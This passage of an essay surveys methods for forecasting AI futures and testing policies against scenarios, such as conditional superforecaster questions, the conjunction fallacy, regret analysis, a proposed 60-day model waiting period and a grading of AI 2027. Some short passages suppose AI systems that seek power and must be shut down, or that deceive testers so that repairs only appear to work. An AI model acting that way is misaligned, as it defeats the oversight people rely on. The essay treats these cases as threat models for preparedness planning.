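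The same answers show that the rankings are fragile. This question ranked first among those for 2030, with an average score of 3.55% across the eight superforecasters, but without that one person the average would have been about 0.5%. The differences between individual questions were not statistically significant.

In the main result, which compared whole sets of questions, those from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites (p = .025). The comparison favoured the new method, because the sites' users had not written their questions to be informative about extinction, and the eight superforecasters who rated the final questions had also helped to select them from the 75. Informativeness here also means what people *expect* to learn, and nobody will know before 2030 whether they change their minds as they predicted.

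McCaslin and colleagues then combined four of the questions into scenarios. Besides the event about exclusion from bank accounts and elections, these covered cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction, AI causing over a million deaths without an effective response, and a costly AI system that developers had to shut down because it was seeking power. Each event could either happen or not, which gave 16 possible scenarios. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each scenario and the risk of extinction within it. The 16 scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%.

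If none of the four events happened, the superforecasters would cut their estimate of extinction to about a third of its current value. If all four happened, they would raise it nearly 11-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. Even then, they would be less worried than the study's concerned experts, who averaged 17% before any of these events. The study deliberately recruited sceptics and worriers, so the size of the gap means little. But much of the disagreement must be about whether terrible events like these would lead to extinction.

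The study also gives an example of a condition that carries unintended information. One question was what it would mean if no aligned AGI existed by 2070. Experts on average raised their risk estimates by half. Superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth, probably because they thought a world with no aligned AGI was likely to have no AGI at all.

The method takes a lot of labour, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could do some of it. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes a dashboard launched that September, on which a group of leading models automatically forecasts catastrophic risks. FRI says the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy. If they do as well on conditional questions, asking them about all 16 scenarios every week would cost very little.

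### Panels that rate named scenarios

FRI has also asked a large panel about named scenarios. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. FRI's announcement reported a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress.

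A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the experts had not been giving the probability of each scenario, and FRI agreed to correct part of the wording. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) accurately reports, the question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as closest to reality. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. That expert would answer "25%" for the rapid scenario while believing it had no chance of being the panel's most popular choice. The phrase "closest to reality" also groups a world far beyond the rapid scenario with one that barely resembles it.

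A later question avoided the problem by asking directly for the probability of each level on a scale of impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. For 2040, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be as important as electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures. Over the previous nine months, both groups had shifted their forecasts towards greater impact, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

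The same panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Six months later, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of existing before 2028. Some of this gap comes from definitions, since the panel's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour and convince over half of the panel. The panel also answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Still, these explanations seem too small for a gap of more than two decades. Recent forecasting errors are a reason to discount the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had underestimated it too.

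### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

The main danger in using a story as a forecast is that a reader who finds each step likely may conclude that the whole story is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step were 90% likely, it would be about 35%, and at 70%, about 3%.

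Detail makes this worse, because each addition lowers a story's probability but can make it more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Both events together can't be likelier than the suspension alone, yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the pair and 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

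The error also occurs when people see both options together. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. When the two researchers asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of students gave the second a higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, 25% did. A scenario writer can likewise ask how many of 100 possible futures contain the first event, and then how many of those also contain the next.

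Merely picturing an event can have a similar effect. In a study by John Carroll (1978), people imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, and afterwards thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) also measured behaviour. They gave some householders in Arizona information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

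Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine having a fictitious disease. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, these students thought they were less likely to catch it than students who hadn't tried to imagine it. This suggests that readers of AI scenarios may find a vivid story about a cyberattack too credible, and a strange future less credible because they struggle to picture it.

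Tetlock tested scenario exercises on experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists on Canada judged whether Quebec would secede, and specialists on Japan judged that country's prospects. Both groups gave probabilities before and after working through detailed stories of how different outcomes might come about. The outcomes were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. After the exercise, the totals were well above 1, because the experts raised the probability of each outcome when they worked through its story, and few lowered the others to compensate. Their forecasts also became less accurate, as they gave too much weight to dramatic changes that never happened.

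The exercise did the most harm to the experts Tetlock calls "foxes". They draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who have one big theory. Foxes found more of the stories believable, so the openness that normally helped them became a weakness when they were given one new possibility after another.

A simple safeguard is to make the probabilities add up, as FRI did with its 16 scenarios. This prevents inflated totals but may not prevent every shift in the forecasts. Between FRI's main survey and the survey of scenarios, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events over those months or the exercise had changed their minds.

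Tetlock's experts overestimated change in countries that stayed fairly stable. Many AI forecasters have recently underestimated change, so a scenario exercise that made change feel more likely might have improved their forecasts. But that improvement would have been luck, because the exercise makes change feel more likely whether or not it is coming.

### A story can be unlikely and still be the best guess

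Critics of detailed scenarios can take the arithmetic further by pointing out that each step may be plausible on its own while the combination is very unlikely. A story might need a government careless enough to let a spy steal a model in March and competent enough to negotiate and verify a treaty by December. A writer who judges each step separately could give both a high probability. But the treaty's probability should be estimated for a government that has already let the theft happen, and it may then be 20% rather than 80%. Writers may be tempted to skip this check because they have a story to finish.

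This objection applies much less to the story's outcome than to the story itself, because many paths can lead to the same outcome. Suppose a ten-step story that ends in superintelligence by 2030 has an 11% chance of coming true, and that superintelligence by 2030 has a 50% chance even if the story fails. The overall chance of superintelligence by 2030 is then about 55%. Refuting one step of the story would change that figure little unless most of the other paths also depended on that step.

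Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the fifth should be much better than even. Likewise, if AI automates all coding in 2027, several reasons for doubting the next step will no longer apply.

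The most likely path can also be unlikely to happen. If each of the ten steps has an 80% chance of going as written and two alternatives with a 10% chance each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible paths. The written story has an 11% chance, while the next most likely path has only 1.3%. The story may still be nearly right, since the chance that no more than two steps go differently is about 68%, provided that a wrong step doesn't change the chances for later ones.

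The year in the title of *AI 2027* was likewise its authors' modal (most likely) year, not their median. The modal year is a sensible setting for a single story. But a government deciding when safeguards must be ready needs to know how much probability lies before each date, and neither the mode nor the median gives enough information.

### Should scenario writers give probabilities?

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and study the decisions that could lead there, rather than focus on the one rated most likely. GO-Science's scenarios are meant for testing policies against every future in the set, and it doesn't rank them by likelihood either. Probabilities would also be awkward for this set because the real future may mix several scenarios, and the probabilities of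 overlapping outcomes need not add up to 100%.

There are better reasons for refusing to forecast than fear of being wrong. *Limits of Prediction*, an essay in the CIA's journal, says that intelligence analysts predict well when they extend present trends, but that even the most seasoned might as well guess at random about breaks from the norm and long-term change. Transformative AI is both a break from the norm and a long-term change. Putting numbers on outcomes can also stop people from thinking about the unlikely ones, because people tend to round small probabilities down to zero, as Montgomery and Nelson (2020) point out in *The Rise of the Futurists*. Before September 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them because they thought the plot highly unlikely.

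But planners who ignore probability have no way to limit what they prepare for. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. The doctrine fed the alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes. They also cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made accidental war more likely.

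Scenario writers who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them, because discarding a future as "implausible" means judging its probability too low. In 2020, Montgomery and Nelson advised planners to avoid scenarios that rest on heroic assumptions, such as that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a point of runaway technological change. By late 2026, some serious forecasters thought something close to it might be a year or two away. If Montgomery and Nelson had given a probability, such as 1% by 2030, someone could have tracked it and noticed when it needed to change.

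Take-Off, the fastest of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, put AI's score on the research test RE-Bench at 1.21 by the end of 2025. This was also the median prediction on Metaculus, so forecasters thought AI was about as likely as not to score higher than the scenario assumed. The Centre notes the match in an appendix but doesn't draw attention to it. A policymaker who saw the scenarios without probabilities could easily have dismissed Take-Off as a remote possibility.

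Even rough numbers can change a decision. A precaution that costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent £20 billion of damage is worth buying if the chance of the damage is above 5%. An official told only that the damage is "plausible" can't tell whether to buy it. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to a few broad levels, like those that analysts express with words such as "likely", and found that accuracy fell consistently. The forecasts came from a tournament whose questions resolved fairly soon, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2040.

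Writers could reconcile the two sides by putting probabilities on the dimensions of a scenario instead of on the whole story. A full story has a tiny chance of happening exactly as written, so its probability is of little use to planners. The Centre for Future Generations' nine true-or-false statements already come close to passing the clairvoyance test. If each had a date, forecasters could estimate them one at a time and then conditionally, for example the chance of a multilateral agreement if the US lead is narrow. *AI 2040* did something similar by publishing a range of odds for each of its lettered plans, with an "other" category for everything else.

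## Testing policies against scenarios

Officials can use scenarios to test a policy in two ways. They can run it through a set of scenarios and look for the futures in which it fails, or they can write one detailed future in which the policy has to work and check whether the story is coherent. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls the second method scenario scrutiny and distinguishes it from scenario planning, which explores the range of possible futures. Scrutiny checks and strengthens a single plan.

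Both tests can be applied to Dario Amodei's proposal that AI companies should have to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as proposing an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Suppose the United States makes a 60-day wait compulsory.

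### Running a policy through a scenario set

GO-Science suggests questions for British departments to ask about each of its five scenarios. Could the department still meet its objectives, and what would get easier or harder? What would it need to measure to tell whether the scenario was approaching? Where does the plan fail, and which changes would help in several scenarios? Departments should also ask whether their own plan makes some scenarios more likely, because the scenarios would then depend partly on the plan being tested.

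The guidance turns these questions into three exercises. In a stress test, officials test a policy against all five scenarios and note who gains, who loses and what they would have to change. In backcasting, they choose the future they want and work back from 2030 to find the steps that lead to it. The third exercise adds a shock, which may be a failed policy, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. In one of GO-Science's examples, safety checks agreed between governments and leading companies might fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses.

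A stress test of the 60-day wait might look like this:

| Scenario | What the wait might achieve | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Little, because AI has not fully automated research | Companies lobby against a cost with no visible benefit |
| Open Frontier | Slows American companies | Developers abroad carry on, and open models are nearly as good |
| Augmented Growth | Gives testers time, under standards that allies share | Other countries may break the standards unnoticed |
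| Transformation Economy | Few companies lead, so inspectors have few to watch | Countries barely cooperate, so foreign rivals don't wait |
| Take-Off | Slows the self-improvement it was designed for | China is close behind, and the AI hides its goals from testers |

Foreign developers are a problem in every row but the first. An official seeing this would start talks about matching rules abroad and keep that task separate from those the government can do alone. The wait could help most in Take-Off, but it is also hardest to maintain there. AI systems in that scenario deceive their testers so well that repairs seem to work, so 60 days of testing might find nothing.

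American officials also face a difficulty that British officials don't, because GO-Science left British policy out of its scenarios but included American policy. In Take-Off, the race has already pushed safety aside, and a government that behaves this way might never have passed the rule being tested, or might quickly suspend it.

Britain's health department tested its strategies against three of the five scenarios, the ones where AI progress continues or accelerates, and extended each further into the future. It kept the comparison orderly by assessing the same effects in each scenario, namely those on patients, staff, equality and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about whether the results were credible. But the department left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, so it could not check which plans would waste money if progress slowed,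 or which would fail if cheap open models made attacks on hospitals common.

### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

A stress test starts from a proposed policy, whereas Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from crises and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each.

They object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for the top of the list. Pandemic influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which was the defining feature of COVID-19. Picking scenarios by hand can also go wrong. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used to decide which capabilities the country needed, 12 concerned terrorism.

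Mengesha and colleagues fixed their dimensions before collecting scenarios. They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three either/or axes from a list of six. The axes for loss of control are whether a few actors or many have the dangerous capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively. Three axes give eight combinations, and they looked for a published scenario to fit each one. If several fitted, they took the most severe.

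Four kinds of crisis with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the study reports 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations apparently have no scenario. Fixing the axes in advance shows readers how the scenarios were selected, but it does not make the selection neutral. The researchers accept that another team would have defined a different scenario space.

They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI model that customers are already using. For every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions about each capability. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The rater also scores the capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and for harmful side effects.

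A government can read the resulting matrix using whichever decision rule it prefers. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly and does no severe harm. A government worried only about the worst cases might count only the existential scenarios. The capabilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start work before it has settled how much risk to accept. They recommend two cheap steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators it could rely on.

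Part of this agreement comes from the rules themselves, because four of the five accept any capability that is at least partly effective and so count many of the same cases. The fifth requires the top score for effectiveness, which changes the ranking. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualifies in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed models qualifies in 32%, the highest share. If there were 28 scenarios, these shares would correspond to one scenario and nine. Coordination seems to be useful in nearly all scenarios but rarely enough to stop a crisis.

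The evidence behind the ratings is limited. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters had also built the scenario library. Someone who picks a scenario because it would overwhelm a government is likely to judge later that the government could not improvise a response. For capabilities that no state has ever exercised, the ratings are informed guesses. Mengesha and colleagues say the ranking is tentative, and for a larger study they want one group of experts to argue each case in words and another to score it.

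In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might do little better than one with none. This matters for the 60-day wait because a law that makes companies wait and report what they find depends on an agency that can check the reports, decide what they mean and stop a model. An official testing the wait should find out whether such an agency exists.

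### Choosing by worst-case regret

Mengesha and colleagues take their principles from robust decision making, a method in which planners compare policies across many futures without first agreeing how likely each future is. One common measure is regret, the gap between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best available policy would have done. The planner finds each policy's largest regret in any future and prefers the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

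Here is an invented example with three versions of the waiting rule. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| | Slow progress | Fast progress, long US lead | Fast progress, narrow US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| 60-day wait | 95 | 50 | 60 |
| Nine-month wait | 70 | 90 | 10 |

The best scores in the three columns are 100, 90 and 60. Subtracting each policy's score from the best in its column gives the regrets:

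| | Slow progress | Fast progress, long US lead | Fast progress, narrow US lead | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| 60-day wait | 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Nine-month wait | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The 60-day wait ranks first, although it is the best policy in only one of the three futures. A planner who used probabilities could prefer no wait. If they assigned 90% to slow progress and 5% to each of the other two futures, they would expect 93.5 points from no wait and 91 from the 60-day wait.

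In robust decision making, the planner then looks for the future in which the winning policy does worst and tries to improve the policy there. The 60-day wait loses 40 points when progress is fast and the American lead is long, because the country had time to wait longer. A fourth policy could begin with a 60-day wait and let the agency extend it if the lead proved long. If this policy scored 90, 80 and 55, its worst regret would be only 10.

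Probability still affects the result through the choice of futures. A planner could make "no wait" the winner by adding a fourth column in which China wins decisively after a wait of any length, however unlikely that future is. Mengesha and colleagues concede a similar point about their own matrix, where counting every scenario equally means that the mix of scenarios in the library determines the weighting.

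### Writing one future in which the policy must work

In scenario scrutiny, the writer must write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step the writer asks "What happens next?" and "Is the world in equilibrium?" To answer the first question, the writer has to continue the story past the point where the policy's supporters usually stop. To answer the second, the writer checks whether every actor has already made the moves that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company has an obvious way round a rule, the writer must let the company take it or explain why it doesn't.

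Suppose the 60-day wait becomes law and a company finishes a better model in March. Its researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Meanwhile, the company sells the new model, and a rival laboratory buys access. Amodei's wording would forbid the rival from using it to improve its own models, but someone would then have to check what thousands of customers are doing.

This world is also not in equilibrium, because the law covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. The company would do better to release an improvement every two weeks, each too small to be significant by itself. Lifland calls it generous to assume that a wait would apply to every incremental improvement. The writer has to add a rule that counts small improvements together.

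On day 60 the testers have a worrying result but no proof. The agency may extend the wait, but the company points out that a Chinese rival is two months behind, as in *AI 2027*. If the story ends well only because the agency's director is unusually brave, the law needs a clearer standard for extensions. Writing the story is a way to find clauses missing from the rule, after the stress test has shown in which futures the rule might fail.

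In *AI 2040*, its plan for a US–Chinese slowdown, the AI Futures Project wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While drafting the plan, the group realised that a robust agreement would be far harder without technology to verify it, much of which did not exist. It added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, and also changed its view of what governments should fund now.

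Scrutiny can also show that a policy misses the problem it is meant to solve. The AI Futures Project tests strict legal liability for AI companies against the scenario in *AI 2027*. Such a law might have prevented some risky public releases, but it helps little once a company must choose between running a possibly disloyal model and losing its lead to China. Supporters could answer that the law is meant for misuse by criminals, or that it is one modest part of a larger package, and the Project accepts both answers. For a modest policy, it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy changes the outcome and asking how contrived that scenario has to be.

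Passing the test is a low bar. The Project compares it to submitting a blueprint with a construction bid. A client should insist on seeing a blueprint, but shouldn't award the contract just because the firm has one.

The Project admits several drawbacks. A story does not show which details its writers are sure of, so readers may spend their time disputing minor ones. An official in a hurry can skim a list of principles but not a narrative, although Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* despite its length, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Writers may also become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. The Project considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk, because a policy fitted to one detailed future may fail in others. Its remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions, which returns the planner to something like a scenario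 set.

*AI 2040* puts an international deal before serious domestic regulation, an order that the AI Futures Project itself soon questioned. Either order can make a coherent story, so coherence does not show which is better.

A reader of the Project's essay objected to the equilibrium question, arguing that governments do not act as rational players. If Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump's AI programme on television, neither country's interests would change, but American policy might change a great deal. A footnote in the essay partly answers this. It says that actors may fail to serve their own interests through ignorance or poor coordination, and that the writer should then give the reason. This allows for an impulsive president, but it doesn't help the writer guess what he will do. Testing a policy that depends on one leader's mood requires at least two stories, one for each way he might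 react.

### Letting other people play the actors

In a tabletop exercise, a different person decides each actor's moves, which can bring out inconvenient moves that a lone writer would tend to miss. Each player takes a role, such as the American president, the head of an AI company or the Chinese leadership. A turn stands for a fixed period, perhaps a few months. Players negotiate and submit their actions, sometimes in secret, and an umpire decides the results, which become the starting point for the next turn.

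In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveyed ways of studying the future of AI and judged workshops and role-plays to be perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic, draw on data and combine several fields. He found weaknesses in the alternatives. Novels and films have to entertain, and they feature robots more than less visible kinds of AI. Experts from a single discipline make good arguments but poor predictions. Surveys record what people believe but not why. His conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI.

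The AI Futures Project values its own exercise because each participant pursues the goals of the assigned role, so the stories that emerge are roughly in equilibrium. In a game about the 60-day wait, a player running a company and trying to win would probably think within minutes of splitting one large release into many small ones.

Such a game gives good evidence that a loophole exists, since only one player has to find it. It gives much weaker evidence about how often anything will happen. If companies evaded the wait in 20 games out of 25, that figure would depend on who played and what the umpire allowed. An umpire who thinks AI is hard to align will include more disasters than one who doesn't, and running more games with the same umpire won't correct this. Players also face no real consequences, so one who enjoys drama may start a war that a real president would avoid.

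Avin defends role-play by citing the faults of other methods, and the Project defends it by citing the design of its own game. Both are sensible reasons to play, but neither is based on measuring whether players behave like the people they represent.

### Putting a number on a delay

Scenarios and games can show how a policy might fail, but officials also want to know how much time it would gain. The AI Futures Project estimates this by running its computer model of AI progress with and without the policy and comparing the dates on which AI reaches a given ability. The estimate is the median over many runs with different assumptions.

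Lifland reported such an estimate for Anthropic's decision to start its next pretraining run at least six weeks late. The delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is small mainly because the company's staff still run experiments and improve algorithms with the models they have. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If that model would have made research 6% faster, to use an invented figure, getting it 42 days late would set progress back by about 42 × 0.06 = 2.5 days.

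*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same delay "very substantial" compared with the gaps between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months. Six weeks can considerably affect a company's place in the race while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also leaves out the purpose of the delay, which was to improve security and alignment. It omits other steps a commenter on the post pointed out, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

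Estimates for other measures are much larger:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

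The first three rows are Lifland's. The last is from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), and they call it a rough estimate. In their example of a company without a cap, capabilities research uses 64% of computing power.

A waiting period can delay later milestones by more than its own length because it applies to successive AI models and the lost progress adds up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They considered this disappointing, since Amodei had written of the benefits of gaining an extra year or two. Their results fit Lifland's well, but they used the same model, so the agreement is little evidence that the model is right. The model had badly underestimated the acceleration of AI research only weeks before.

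The comparison is still useful for the official with the 60-day wait, because it suggests that a cap on research computing power would gain perhaps three times as much time. The reason does not depend on the exact figures. During a wait, the company's chips keep working on research with a slightly older model, while a cap takes most of them off research.

### Deciding in advance when to think again

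Officials who choose a policy that does tolerably well in most futures still need to know when to change it. Mengesha and colleagues' method identifies which capabilities a government should hold, but not when to invest in them. Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to set explicit, observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume transformative AI is far off.

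They also want different kinds of policy to respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to abilities that AI systems have demonstrated, and help for displaced workers should respond to changes in employment and wages. But the government has to prepare that help in advance, because new benefit systems take years to legislate and set up. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts.

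Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and crossed other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what it means when AI reaches a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. For Sarma and colleagues, a trigger therefore requires officials to review the plan but leaves the decision to them.

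The first of RAND's triggers could come around May 2027, when the time horizon of public models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, on METR's November trend. But that projection assumes a 50% success rate, and RAND's trigger doesn't specify one. Officials who wanted to use the trigger to review the 60-day wait would have to choose a success rate beforehand, such as 50% or 80%, or they could disagree about whether AI had reached the threshold.

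The second trigger is harder for outsiders to observe. AI companies are in the best position to know how much of their research AI does, but competition and the prospect of regulation give them reasons not to share the figure. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies start measuring it now in a common format, even if they keep the results private at first, so that governments can compare the numbers if they later need them.

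## How accurate past AI scenarios have been

Officials who test a policy against a scenario will want to know how accurate earlier scenarios were. Two can now be checked against events. The first 20 months of *AI 2027* have passed, and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" has reached the last month it covers.

### Turning a story into a score

A grader starts by splitting a scenario into dated claims. Some contain a number, such as a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix bugs in real software. Others describe a situation, such as AI agents that look impressive in demonstrations but bungle many tasks. Anyone can check the test score, but fair graders might disagree about how much bungling would confirm the description.

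A useful measure for numerical predictions is pace, the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time it actually took. If a company's revenue doubles in six months in the scenario and in eight months in reality, the pace is 0.75. A count of hits and misses would treat a scenario that runs slightly late the same as one that gets the direction of change wrong. But pace means little for events that may never happen, such as a treaty. It also has to be calculated separately for each dimension, since fast revenue growth could otherwise hide slow progress in security.

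Scenario sets are much harder to score. Almost any outcome in 2030 would fit some mixture of GO-Science's five scenarios, which have no probabilities attached, so the set can fail only if the outcome falls outside its range. For example, AI writes nearly all code even in the slowest scenario, so it would count against the set if people still wrote most code by hand in 2030. Probabilities would allow a stricter test. If GO-Science had given its fastest scenario a 2% chance and that scenario then happened, readers would have reason to trust its next set less.

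### The authors grade *AI 2027*

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's five authors, graded its predictions for 2025. The main quantitative results were mixed:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | A trend leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
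| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Rising from an estimated starting level | Behind, mainly because the starting estimate was too high |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

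The time-horizon result depends on which prediction is used. Progress roughly matched the authors' model, but the graph published with the scenario contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted.

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. This average is higher largely because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where the scenario did well. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered computing power less informative than direct signs of ability, so they didn't want it to count for nearly half of the result.

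This choice affects the dates a reader would infer. *AI 2027* starts in April 2025 and has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching that calendar by each average gives:

| Average used | Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
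| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Changing only the type of average moves the first date by 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After adjusting for this, they put the two dates at mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They judged most of the descriptions to be on pace. Companies did advertise agents as personal assistants, few people used them at first, and specialised coding agents spread much faster. Some of these successes were easy, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification, which they acknowledge was already true when the scenario was published. But they had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead was two months at most. One reader of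 the grading noted that nobody can check whether a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong, so some of the scenario's most important claims can't be graded.

In July 2026 the authors added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. A fuller regrading in August by the AI Futures Project gave 70–90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. The rise from 65% isn't purely a sign of faster progress, because the Project had dropped the test scores predicted for mid-2025, where the scenario had missed badly, and the predictions of computing power for late 2025, where it had mostly done well.

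The biggest numerical error in August was about AI's prominence among the public. The chosen survey showed no increase, although the authors thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. They may have, but forecasting is easier when forecasters can replace a measure after seeing the result.

The descriptions of 2026 also did less well than those of 2025. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up. In the next one, "China Wakes Up", China merges its AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring chips, but this had apparently not happened. The authors had also given their fictional company security good enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and they later doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level. They had placed China six months behind the American frontier, close to the gap of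 about seven months that they later measured.

The authors graded themselves, which is a weakness because they chose the measures, the averages and the estimates. But some of those choices, including averaging by category, lowered their score.

### The prediction that matters most

The blog Second Thoughts challenged the 65% on other grounds. It argued that the most important measure in the forecast is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the rest of the scenario depends on it, and that this measure was at only 17% of the prediction.

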